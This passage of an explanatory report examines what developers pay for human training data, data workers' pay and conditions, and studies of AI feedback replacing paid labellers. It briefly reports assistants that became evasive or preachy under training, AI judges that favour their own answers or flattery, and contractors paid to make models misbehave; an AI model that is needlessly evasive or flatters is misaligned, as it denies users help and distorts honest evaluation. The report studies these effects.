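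Mercor expects that margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. At 56%, no more than 44 cents of each dollar of revenue could go to contractors, if their pay still counts as a direct cost. The margin could rise without lower wages, because Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds training environments, in July 2026 and can sell the same software to many customers without paying people to make it again. If the forecast is right, vendor revenue will become a worse measure of what data workers earn.

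A developer that buys "human data" from a vendor also pays for some computing, and in Mercor's case for a good deal of it. Mercor's co-founder, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. He gives this as evidence that AI pays for itself. The comparison leaves out the pay of Mercor's contractors, who aren't employees.

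Mercor's most often quoted revenue figures are annualised, which can make the business look larger than its sales so far. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports Foody's statement that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. That means about $167 million in one month, compared with an average of about $102 million a month over the first six months. Sacra estimates that the annualised figure reached $3 billion by the end of October. If so, Mercor was growing very quickly but had not sold $3 billion of work in a year.

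Investors put $750 million into Mercor's November funding round at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. Some of the money bought employees' shares, and Mercor hasn't disclosed how much went to the company. The valuation reflects what investors expect Mercor to earn, not what developers spend on data. In announcing the round, Foody argued that demand for specialised human knowledge grows as models improve. Mercor sells that knowledge, so it has an interest in customers believing this.

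Even with this growth, Mercor's sales are small beside what OpenAI alone plans to spend on training models. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, an average of $16 billion per half-year. Mercor's sales to all its model-building customers in the first half of the year were about $560 million, or 3.5% of that half-year average. Ten vendors of Mercor's size would have sold about $5.6 billion of work, or about a third of it.

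A complete total would also include other vendors' sales and what developers pay contractors they hire themselves. These could raise the share substantially, but they would have to be many times Mercor's sales for human data to cost the biggest developers more than computing.

Mercor's growth depends on a few customers, which the reporters who obtained the documents treat as a business risk. One of them, Hornstein, also drew attention to it in a separate column, *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security attack in March 2026 and had not resumed by July, according to Wired reporting that 茄子 cites. Mercor forecasts that by 2028 AI start-ups and large companies in other industries will together bring it more revenue than model developers do. If so, its revenue will become less useful for estimating what developers spend.

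### The unpaid writing in pretraining

The comparison so far covers work that developers pay for. Pretraining also depends on books, articles, computer code and web pages, and most of their authors receive nothing from AI developers. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, put a price on this writing and argue that developers should compensate its authors.

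They use replacement cost, which is what it would cost to create an equally useful dataset from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. The price of a word is therefore

$3.85 / (30 × 60) = $0.0021

or about $2.14 per thousand words. A 2,000-word blog post costs about $4 and a 300,000-word textbook $642.

Both assumptions are deliberately low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time to think, look anything up or correct a mistake. At these rates the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. By the same method, all of InstructGPT's example answers would cost about $1,000, assuming three words for every four tokens, though OpenAI's 40 contractors must have cost far more.

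The totals are still enormous because the datasets are so large. Kandpal and Raffel studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and estimated that for every model, paying people to write the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose training was unusually cheap. Their training costs include hardware and energy, and for some models also the researchers' pay. Several recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion each. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, $10 billion pays for about 4.7 trillion words, or 2.6 billion hours of typing, which is a year of full-time work for 1.3 million people.

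They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten organisations. The cost was more than 10% of revenue for eight of them, and more than the entire revenue for three.

This is good evidence that language models depend on a vast amount of human work that does not appear in developers' accounts. Whether developers owe the authors this much is a separate question. The authors wrote the text for other reasons, and many had already received a salary, a fee or some other benefit from it. Many developers can also train on the same text without using it up. If ten developers trained on text that would cost $10 billion to replace, charging each of them the full replacement cost would raise $100 billion for work that people did once.

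The $10 billion is also a doubtful estimate of the replacement cost. Kandpal and Raffel set out to price an equally *useful* dataset, but they priced an equally *large* one. Developers collect trillions of words partly because the words are free. If they had to pay, they would buy less text, choose it more carefully and use it more than once. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models were trained on the same data four times with little loss of quality. If that holds at full scale, a developer would need only a quarter as many words, and the cost would fall to $2.5 billion. Developers could also make more use of text released for anyone to use, which already amounts to hundreds of billions or even trillions of words. However, a smaller and better dataset would need skilled writers, who, judging by the *Britannica* example, could cost hundreds of times as much per word.

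Kandpal and Raffel discuss a more basic objection, that training resembles learning. Suppose an engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, uses what they learned to speed up their company's software and gets a promotion. Few people would think the engineer owes the blogger part of the raise. Model developers make a related argument in copyright cases, that training transforms the text into something new. Kandpal and Raffel treat that legal question as unsettled.

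The comparison with the engineer seems weaker when the model competes with the people whose work it learned from. One engineer who reads a blog post doesn't replace the blogger, but a model that answers the same questions for millions of users might take away many of the blog's readers. This could be a good reason to pay the blogger, but the payment would depend on the lost readers or the developer's profits, which have little to do with how long the post took to write.

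Some owners of text, including Reddit, Reuters and The Atlantic, are paid through licensing deals with AI developers. The two sides negotiate the price, which depends on how much the developer wants the text and what else it could use. An individual blogger has little bargaining power, and web pages often don't identify their author in a form that a program could use to send a payment.

Kandpal and Raffel also worry that large upfront payments would leave only the richest companies able to train models, and suggest royalties as one alternative. For example, a 5% royalty on OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion would have raised about $650 million. That is a small fraction of the replacement cost of a large dataset, but more than the $500 million OpenAI forecast it would spend on a year's training data.

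## Who does the work, and what costs fall on them?

Reported pay for data work runs from under $2 an hour for some labellers in Africa to $400 an hour for some American lawyers. Higher pay doesn't bring much security, because clients can stop both low-paid and high-paid projects with little warning. Workers usually bear the cost of waiting, unpaid tests and cancelled projects.

### Pay across the range

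The lowest-paid workers label data for outsourcing companies or do small jobs on crowdwork sites. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* puts pay for such work in Asia, Latin America and Africa at less than $2 an hour. *Exploitation of Data Workers*, by ICCR, an investor coalition that campaigns on social issues, gives about the same figure for many workers in poorer countries, counting their unpaid hours. A letter from US legislators, mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review, cites a median of $1.77 an hour on Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

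Americans who rate search results and chatbot answers can earn close to the minimum wage. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google results for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Telus pays $12 to $14 an hour.

Writers and other graduates often earn more. Katya, the former journalist whose project Mercor cancelled, answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, while a graphic designer on another Mercor project tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, the feature in The Verge that covered Katya's story before 凤凰网 told it in Chinese.

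Workers with scarce expertise are paid the most. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists advertised hourly rates of up to $400 for lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Some workers earn even more, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

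Vendors can advertise very different rates for the same profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the rates from vendors' public job boards, and these were its highest and lowest vendor medians on 4 December 2026.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 4.9 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 7.1 |
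| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 10 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 3.7 |

Some of this gap exists because vendors hire in different countries, but a gap remains among jobs open to US residents. For those jobs, in a broader category that combines law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 and Volga Partners $24. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying vendor advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The categories are loose, since "medicine and nursing" presumably covers both surgeons and nursing assistants. The figures also show advertised pay, not earnings, and come from a job board that benefits when the work looks attractive.

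Many of these workers have few other options. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid group as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and full-time employees taking a side job. *Data Workers' Inquiry*, published by the German political foundation FES, describes outsourcing companies that recruit in Kenyan slums and among refugees. It adds that some migrants in Germany hold residence permits tied to their contracts, so complaining or leaving is risky.

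### The Kenyan labellers

The best-known case from the bottom of the range involves OpenAI. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label passages describing sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a program to detect such text and filter it from ChatGPT's output and training data.

Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The contracts set a price of $12.50 an hour, so workers took home at most 16% of it. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its buildings, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. By comparison, Mercor now pays its contractors roughly two-thirds of its revenue, though that is before they pay tax.

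Workers told Perrigo that they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, or one every eight minutes or so. Several workers said the material had caused them lasting psychological harm and that the counselling was inadequate. Sama ended the contracts in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. The workers no longer had to read the passages, but most moved to projects without the monthly bonus for explicit material, and others lost their jobs.

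In July 2023, former workers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate the arrangement. Organising has since spread well beyond this project. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes data workers who pursued legal action and professional recognition after losing their jobs. It reports that they object to the conditions, not to the work itself.

The work has continued. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas reports for the news agency AFP on a movement for better pay that stretches from Kenya to Colombia. One Kenyan labeller, Ephantus Kanyugi, described spending whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes without mental health support.

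### A survey of American data workers

Low pay and unpaid time also affect data workers in richer countries. *Data Workers Behind The Big Tech AI Boom* (2025), an Alphabet Workers Union press release from 30 September, announced the results of a survey of American data workers. The union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), ran the survey with TechEquity, a campaign group.

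AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their survey questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks between April and July 2025. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 respondents for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year.

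| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at least three hours a week for tasks | 66% |
| Wait more than eight hours a week | 26% |
| Get paid when no tasks are available | 30% |
| Get no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Get no pay for training | 26% |
| Have been suspended at some point | 31% |
| Have health insurance from the employer | 23% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Get no mental health support from the employer | 62% |

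Among respondents who had been suspended, 88% got no pay during the suspension. Only 14% of respondents thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear.

People who hear about a survey through a union or worker network and choose to answer it may well be unhappier than other data workers. The percentages therefore describe these 160 people, and how far they apply to other data workers is unknown. Futurism repeats two very similar numbers, 86% struggling to pay their bills and nearly a quarter on public assistance, as facts about data workers in general. These numbers appear to come from the same survey, so they are probably not independent evidence.

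Some of the summary's wording is also stronger than the answers support. It states that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack the training for, but this counts everyone who didn't answer "never". A smaller share, 46%, said it happened several times a week or more, which is still bad.

The survey is better evidence that unpaid waiting, unexplained suspensions and unrealistic time limits occur, because respondents at several vendors described them independently. Journalists have since heard similar complaints from experts who are paid much more.

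### What an hourly rate is worth

An advertised rate covers only the hours for which the vendor pays. The worker's effective wage is

effective wage = advertised rate × paid hours / all hours spent

Workers spend time applying, taking tests, completing training, reading instructions and waiting. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker, John, who spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened. It reports that many remote workers in Europe and the US also aren't paid for meetings or talks with managers.

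The first three rows below combine the survey's median pay and paid hours with different amounts of waiting. The other rows are invented examples that use the $45 rate from Katya's advertisement.

| Worker | Rate | Paid hours | Unpaid hours | Effective wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who never waits | $15 | 29 | 0 | $15.00 |
| Rater who waits three hours | $15 | 29 | 3 | $13.59 |
| Rater who waits eight hours | $15 | 29 | 8 | $11.76 |
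| Writer on a full week's project | $45 | 40 | 10 | $36.00 |
| Writer whose project stops after two days | $45 | 16 | 10 | $27.69 |
| Writer competing for scarce tasks | $45 | 10 | 20 | $15.00 |

The last writer earns no more per hour than the first rater, although the writer's advertised rate is three times as high. Survey respondents were asked whether they had ever calculated their own actual hourly pay. Only 22 had, and 73% of those believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

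Counting every hour of waiting as lost can overstate what workers give up, because someone who can cook dinner until a task appears loses less than someone who has to watch the screen. American labour law makes a similar distinction for employees. An employer generally has to pay for waiting that is part of the job, but not for time that employees can use for their own purposes. In the survey, 66% said they spent at least three hours a week sitting at their computers waiting for tasks, which sounds more like waiting that is part of the job.

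Time limits can cut the effective wage even when there is plenty of work. One Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, however long the video was. If the check takes ten minutes, a rate of $14 an hour becomes $7, which is below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Some tasks pay workers only if they succeed. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, had two hours to make a model misbehave and got nothing if it didn't. Suppose the rate is $30 an hour, every attempt takes the full two hours, and three in five succeed. The effective wage is then $18 an hour. It falls further as models get harder to break, even if the advertised rate stays the same.

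Low hours can also keep incomes modest despite high hourly rates. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) repeats a New York Times report that Mercor pays more than 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day per contractor, or roughly three hours' work at $45 an hour.

### Stop-start work for experts

The way developers buy data makes these gaps hard to avoid. In the usual sequence, as Dzieza describes it, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, for example, and asks a vendor for data. The vendor recruits chemists, who produce a batch and then stop while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. If the developer comes back with new instructions that make each task slower, the vendor's original price is too low, and the vendor may cut pay or allow less time. The developer may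 instead decide that it only wants organic chemists, or that it has enough data.

A vendor would pay salaried chemists to wait during these pauses, but it pays contractors nothing, so they bear the cost. The vendor also has good reason to recruit more contractors than it needs, so that the next batch gets done quickly. Katya's second Mercor project had too little work for the people on it. When managers announced new tasks on Slack, everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out.

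Pay can also fall from one project to the next. In November 2025, Mercor ended the video-tagging project that paid $21 an hour and invited the workers to do the same job on a new project for $16 an hour, which was 24% less and below California's minimum wage. About 5,000 people had been on the original project. If that many each worked 20 hours a week on the new one, the cut would reduce total pay by about $500,000 a week.

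Mercor requires many contractors to install Insightful, a program that records what they do on their computers and can flag time as unproductive. Chris, a former television producer, was so worried about missing his targets that he switched it off while he read instructions, and worked for free when a task ran over. This probably made things worse for everyone, since a vendor that sees only the recorded time will conclude that the target can be met. Vendors say they need the software to count hours accurately and to catch people who use AI to do the work.

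Confidentiality makes it harder for workers to improve their position. Contractors who find out which developer they work for are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this secrecy gives developers pricing power, because workers cannot prove their experience to the next employer. It presumably also helps such different rates for similar work persist.

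The public knows little about this work. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information.

Workers also face the prospect of training their replacement. A man with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for a year, on questions the model couldn't answer. As the model improved, he struggled to write even one a week, and then the project ended. He had been out of work for five months when they spoke. Human Resources Director repeats a similar account from Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who worked for Mercor, who said the model stopped needing her corrections within about a week.

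In these accounts, people run out of data work, which is different from AI taking over their original professions. But some had already lost work in those professions. Chris's former employer used ChatGPT to draft episodes of the show he had worked on.

An expert who refuses to take part loses the income but does not protect the profession, because the vendor can hire someone else. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that professions may therefore need organisations similar to unions, with some collective ownership of data, to stop members from underbidding each other. That would be hard to arrange across borders, since a willing group in another country could supply much of the same knowledge.

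### The case for the work

Many people want these jobs. Respondents to the union's own survey valued working from home at hours they could choose, and many wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved. A third reported a disability. One respondent had moved back to online work after catching COVID three times in a job on campus and having worse lasting symptoms each time.

The pay can also be much better than workers' other options. Futurism describes a woman with a PhD who was living on food stamps when she applied for a Mercor job at $55 an hour, far more than she made as a cashier and substitute teacher. A recent journalism graduate told Nieman Lab that Outlier offered remote work and "good pay if you're consistent with it" while she looked for a staff job. Dzieza interviewed a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

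Mercor replies to its critics that contractors sign up for projects, which can pause or end at any time. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who had expected something closer to a full-time job.

The argument about pay is strong for anyone who gets enough hours. If a cashier earns $18 an hour for a 40-hour week (an illustrative figure), a data worker earning $55 an hour needs only about 13 paid hours to match that income. But she can't count on getting 13 hours, and she may have to keep the rest of her week free in case work becomes available. The cashier can also prove a steady income to a landlord more easily.

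Flexibility varies even more. Workers have it if they can log in whenever they like and find work, but 85% of the survey's respondents had to be on call when no tasks were available. The vendor had most of the flexibility in the case of Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother who worked for Mercor. She told Dzieza about tasks arriving at seven in the evening, when her child had just come home.

In Kenya, the labellers' pay compares less favourably with local wages than the companies suggest. *Time* noted that the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour when Sama's staff were labelling for OpenAI. The lowest-paid staff earned $1.32 an hour after tax, which is close to the minimum for a receptionist, whose job is far less distressing.

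People accept the work because it pays more than their alternatives, but that doesn't justify the vendor leaving waiting time unpaid or withholding counselling. Many workers seem to want the job and also want somebody to pay for the waiting time and counselling.

### What the courts have to decide

Most of the American lawsuits concern whether data workers are really independent contractors. Employees, unlike contractors, have a right to the minimum wage, overtime and compensation for injuries at work. Contractors also pay the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare tax, which is 7.65% of an employee's wages. Even so, contractors in the survey reported a median of $20.50 an hour, slightly less than the $21 reported by full-time employees.

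California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. Time-tracking software, fixed targets and required meetings make it harder to prove that the company lacks control. A company that sells training data may find it even harder to prove that the work falls outside its usual business, although it could argue that its business is matching experts with clients.

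Dzieza reported that by March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor within six months. They claimed that the company exercised "extraordinary control" over people it called contractors. According to one suit, a worker learned only after accepting a project that he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and he risked losing access to work if he withdrew. Surge AI and Scale AI had faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling. A settlement pays the workers in the case, but the court does not decide whether others doing the same work are contractors. Moneywise also describes cases over contractor status as still open.

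In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI in a federal court in California, saying that prompts about violence and abuse had traumatised them and that they had lacked adequate support. In Kenya, more than 180 former Facebook moderators are suing Meta and Sama. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could face trial there, but did not decide whether Meta is liable. In reports to the court that December, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of the moderators. They had been checking social media posts, not training chatbots, but the reports suggest what prolonged exposure to this kind of material might do.

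Even a clear victory for the workers might not last. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, told Dzieza that these workers are in some ways more replaceable than Uber drivers. Uber needs drivers in the city where it operates, so a city can regulate it, but a data vendor can often recruit elsewhere.

### When bad conditions make bad data

The same time pressure that lowers a worker's wage can also make the labels less accurate. *Human Resources Director* cites the *Guardian*'s 2025 reporting on a woman who rated Google's AI through GlobalLogic. Her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. If those words contain ten claims worth checking, she has at most 90 seconds for each. The Telus worker with five minutes to check a three-hour video could watch less than 3% of it at normal speed.

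Rushed raters don't have time to check answers, so they will probably give more weight to length, fluency and a confident tone, which are visible at a glance. Many of them would share this bias, so extra labels wouldn't remove it.

Some instructions require judgements that workers aren't qualified to make. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to assess, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training could reasonably mark a fluent answer as clear and helpful when a doctor might notice that it recommends the wrong dose.

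Pressure also encourages people to use AI in secret. A retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor cut her target from eight hours a task to five, and then to three and a half. Her job was to write requests that a model would fail at. She turned off the tracking software, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write them, and then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI. Because the software didn't record this time, her logged hours would have made the shorter target look reasonable.

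This evidence comes mostly from workers who are unhappy with their conditions, and it doesn't measure how much worse the data gets. A developer could measure this fairly easily by giving the same tasks to two similar groups, one paid by the hour with no time limit and the other working under the usual pressure. Experts would then check both sets of labels.

Vendors may have little reason to run that test, because they don't pay for all of the wasted hours. A fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that projects often went through three or four quick revisions of the instructions, wasting hundreds of paid and unpaid hours. The fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused about 75% of bad or unusable work. Even if the true figure is far lower, a vendor that had to pay for every wasted hour would probably write better instructions.

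## Can AI feedback or another model's answers replace paid people?

Some data workers secretly use chatbots to do their tasks. Developers can openly use models for the same work, for much less money than they pay people. Models now write most example answers and make many of the comparisons that people used to make. Developers still pay people for the hardest cases and for the tests that show whether the training worked. The low price of a model's work also leaves out what somebody paid to train that model.

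### Judging by written principles

Anthropic ran the first well-documented large experiment with AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking anyone to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles and had a model apply them in two stages.

The first stage produces example answers. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback, so it would help with almost anything. They gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. The new answer advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers did this four times for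 each prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

The second stage is RLHF with a model in the labeller's place. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B. A separate feedback model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and gives a probability to each letter. If it gives A 0.54 and B 0.18, A's share of the total, q, is 0.75. The reward model then learns from that share:

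loss = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. The loss is lowest when Δ = log(q / (1 − q)), which is about 1.1 in this example. If the label recorded only that A won, q would be 1, and the loss would keep falling as Δ grew. Bai and colleagues got much better results from the probabilities than from plain choices. When they let the feedback model reason before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, so they limited q to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

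People still did much of the work. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model wrote another 140,335. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. At $1 per human comparison and one cent per AI comparison, the whole set would cost about $137,000, which is 57% less than the $318,000 it would cost if people had made every comparison. Human labels account for almost all of the $137,000. Crowdworkers also made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models.

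In those tests, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. Part of this difference may be due to a change in the instructions given to crowdworkers. Crowdworkers had earlier rewarded evasive answers, so the assistant trained on their labels learned to be evasive. For the new tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged the question.

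The method's main practical advantage is that a developer who changes its mind, for example about evasiveness, can edit a principle and rerun the feedback model instead of paying people to label everything again. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage overreaction after their assistant became preachy and told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The answers seemed to improve.

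The drawback is that far fewer people decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic's crowdworkers had applied their own ideas of harm thousands of times. Under the new method, every harmlessness label depended on 16 principles that a few researchers had chosen, by their own account, in a fairly ad hoc way.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, replaces the people who write answers. The developer collects prompts, sends them to a strong model (the teacher), throws out the poor answers, and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest, just as it would on human-written answers.

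A student trained this way sees only the teacher's writing. Once it writes for itself, it makes mistakes the teacher never made, and it has had no practice in recovering from them. Lambert describes a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher grades every token:

signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the signal is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, the signal is about −2.3. A person could hardly grade this finely. The method needs the teacher's probabilities, and often needs both models to split text into the same tokens, so it mainly suits developers who have the teacher's weights. A competitor with access only to a chatbot has to train on its written answers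 instead.

Distillation has also produced datasets far larger than people could have written. Stanford's Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, has about 10 million tokens of training text, Tülu 3 has about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion. Typing 10 billion tokens at 30 words a minute would take about 4.2 million hours and cost $83 million at $20 an hour. Nobody would have bought that much writing for an open dataset, so most of these tokens did not take work away from paid writers.

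A common worry is model collapse, in which models trained on their own output lose rare facts and styles and repeat their mistakes. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this by using several teacher models, removing duplicates, filtering strictly and mixing in human data.

### Cheap, consistent and biased

At Lambert's 2026 prices, AI feedback is at least 100 times cheaper than human comparisons. AI labels are also less noisy, but they are biased, while human labels have little bias. This trade-off matters more as the budget grows.

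Suppose readers are evenly split between preferring short and long answers, and a developer tries to estimate this split from labels. If the labellers are typical readers, the usual error from n labels is 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 labels and half a point for 10,000. If a model instead does the labelling and picks the longer answer 55% of the time, the estimate will be about 5 points off however many labels it produces. $100 buys either 100 human labels or 10,000 AI labels, with about the same error. AI labels are the better buy on a smaller budget, but human labels are better on a larger one because their error keeps shrinking as more are added.

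AI judges have biases, such as preferring their own answers to other models'. Human labellers share some biases with them, such as a weakness for flattery, so whether an AI judge has "little bias" depends on what it is compared with.

Synthetic data has replaced people to different degrees at different stages, according to Lambert.

| Work | What models do | What people are still paid for |
|---|---|---|
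| Example answers | Write most of them | Some of the hardest reasoning problems |
| Comparisons | Make most of them in academic projects | Comparisons for leading developers, who see the data as a competitive advantage |
| Tests | Score the answers | Writing the questions and establishing the right answers |

The middle row is the most disputed. Academic studies often find that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but leading developers keep buying human comparisons and rarely publish their reasons. They may know something the studies missed, or they may be slow to change an expensive practice. Some research that Lambert cites suggests a compromise, in which people label a set of difficult cases and a model labels the rest. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add people as the project grows.

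### The same money spent two ways

Most earlier studies compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which ignores the main attraction of AI labels, their lower price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared equal budgets instead. They trained three pretrained models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two tasks: giving helpful answers in conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers in a dataset, then trained it directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

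The human comparisons came from existing datasets. For helpfulness, the researchers used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. For summaries, they used OpenAI's TL;DR dataset.

The researchers made their own synthetic comparisons using two models. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 generated both sides of a conversation between an assistant and a user with a randomly chosen persona, then wrote two versions of the last answer. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, compared the two versions 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority result determined which was better. For summaries, Tülu generated a post and two summaries of it. Filters removed about half of Tülu's output.

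A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30, while a synthetic one cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries. Almost all of the money for synthetic comparisons went on voting. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56 in total, and judging them by vote cost $1,053.

| Budget | Human comparisons | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
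| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

They also tested budgets of $200 and $300. To measure quality, they had each trained model answer 2,048 test prompts and used another model, gpt-oss-20b, to choose between each answer and a reference answer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b chose the trained model's answer.

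Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of its improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more data stopped helping and could even do harm. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, as the model increasingly stopped mid-sentence.

By contrast, HelpSteer3 barely improved the models at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The researchers didn't test any budget between $1,000 and $13,000 on helpfulness, so human data might have caught up well below $13,000.

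Human data never matched synthetic data on summaries. Llama reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human comparisons, perhaps because a small dataset damaged a skill the model already had. It recovered after about 6,000 comparisons and reached 53% with 12,000, which cost $15,600.

Combining human and synthetic data didn't help either. The researchers split a $13,000 budget between the two, with 95% to 99% going to human data. Even when human data got $12,870, the remaining $130 bought more helpfulness comparisons. The average result almost never beat the better single source, and sometimes fell below both. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%. The human summaries seem to have done harm, because about $100 of synthetic data had produced most of the improvement on its own.

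The mixtures failed when the researchers simply pooled the data, which is different from paying people to label the cases that are hard for a model. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next, and this seems the more promising way to combine human and model-generated data.

The study also shows how much the quality of human data can vary. Training on SHP, which is based on Reddit votes, made every model worse, presumably because a comment can win votes for being funny or easy to spot rather than helpful.

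### Small models, a model as judge and an old price

All the trained models were small, and one 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of that data, not the budget, limited improvement. A stronger model might write better data, and human data would then need an even larger budget to compete. But larger trained models might learn more from each human comparison, so it isn't clear how the result would change for a leading developer.

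Using a model to judge the results is a bigger concern. The researchers checked the judge against two of their own team on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one 72% of the time and the other 76%, and the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. So the judge did about as well as another person would, although with 50 comparisons each figure could be off by about 12 points.

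But one language model chose the training labels and another graded the results, so any preference the two models share would be counted as quality. A preference for long answers, which is a common bias, can't explain the helpfulness results, because models trained on synthetic data gave much shorter answers than those trained on HelpSteer3. For summaries, the grading instructions penalised repetition and gave no credit for secondary details, which may have favoured the models trained on synthetic data. Their summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human comparisons.

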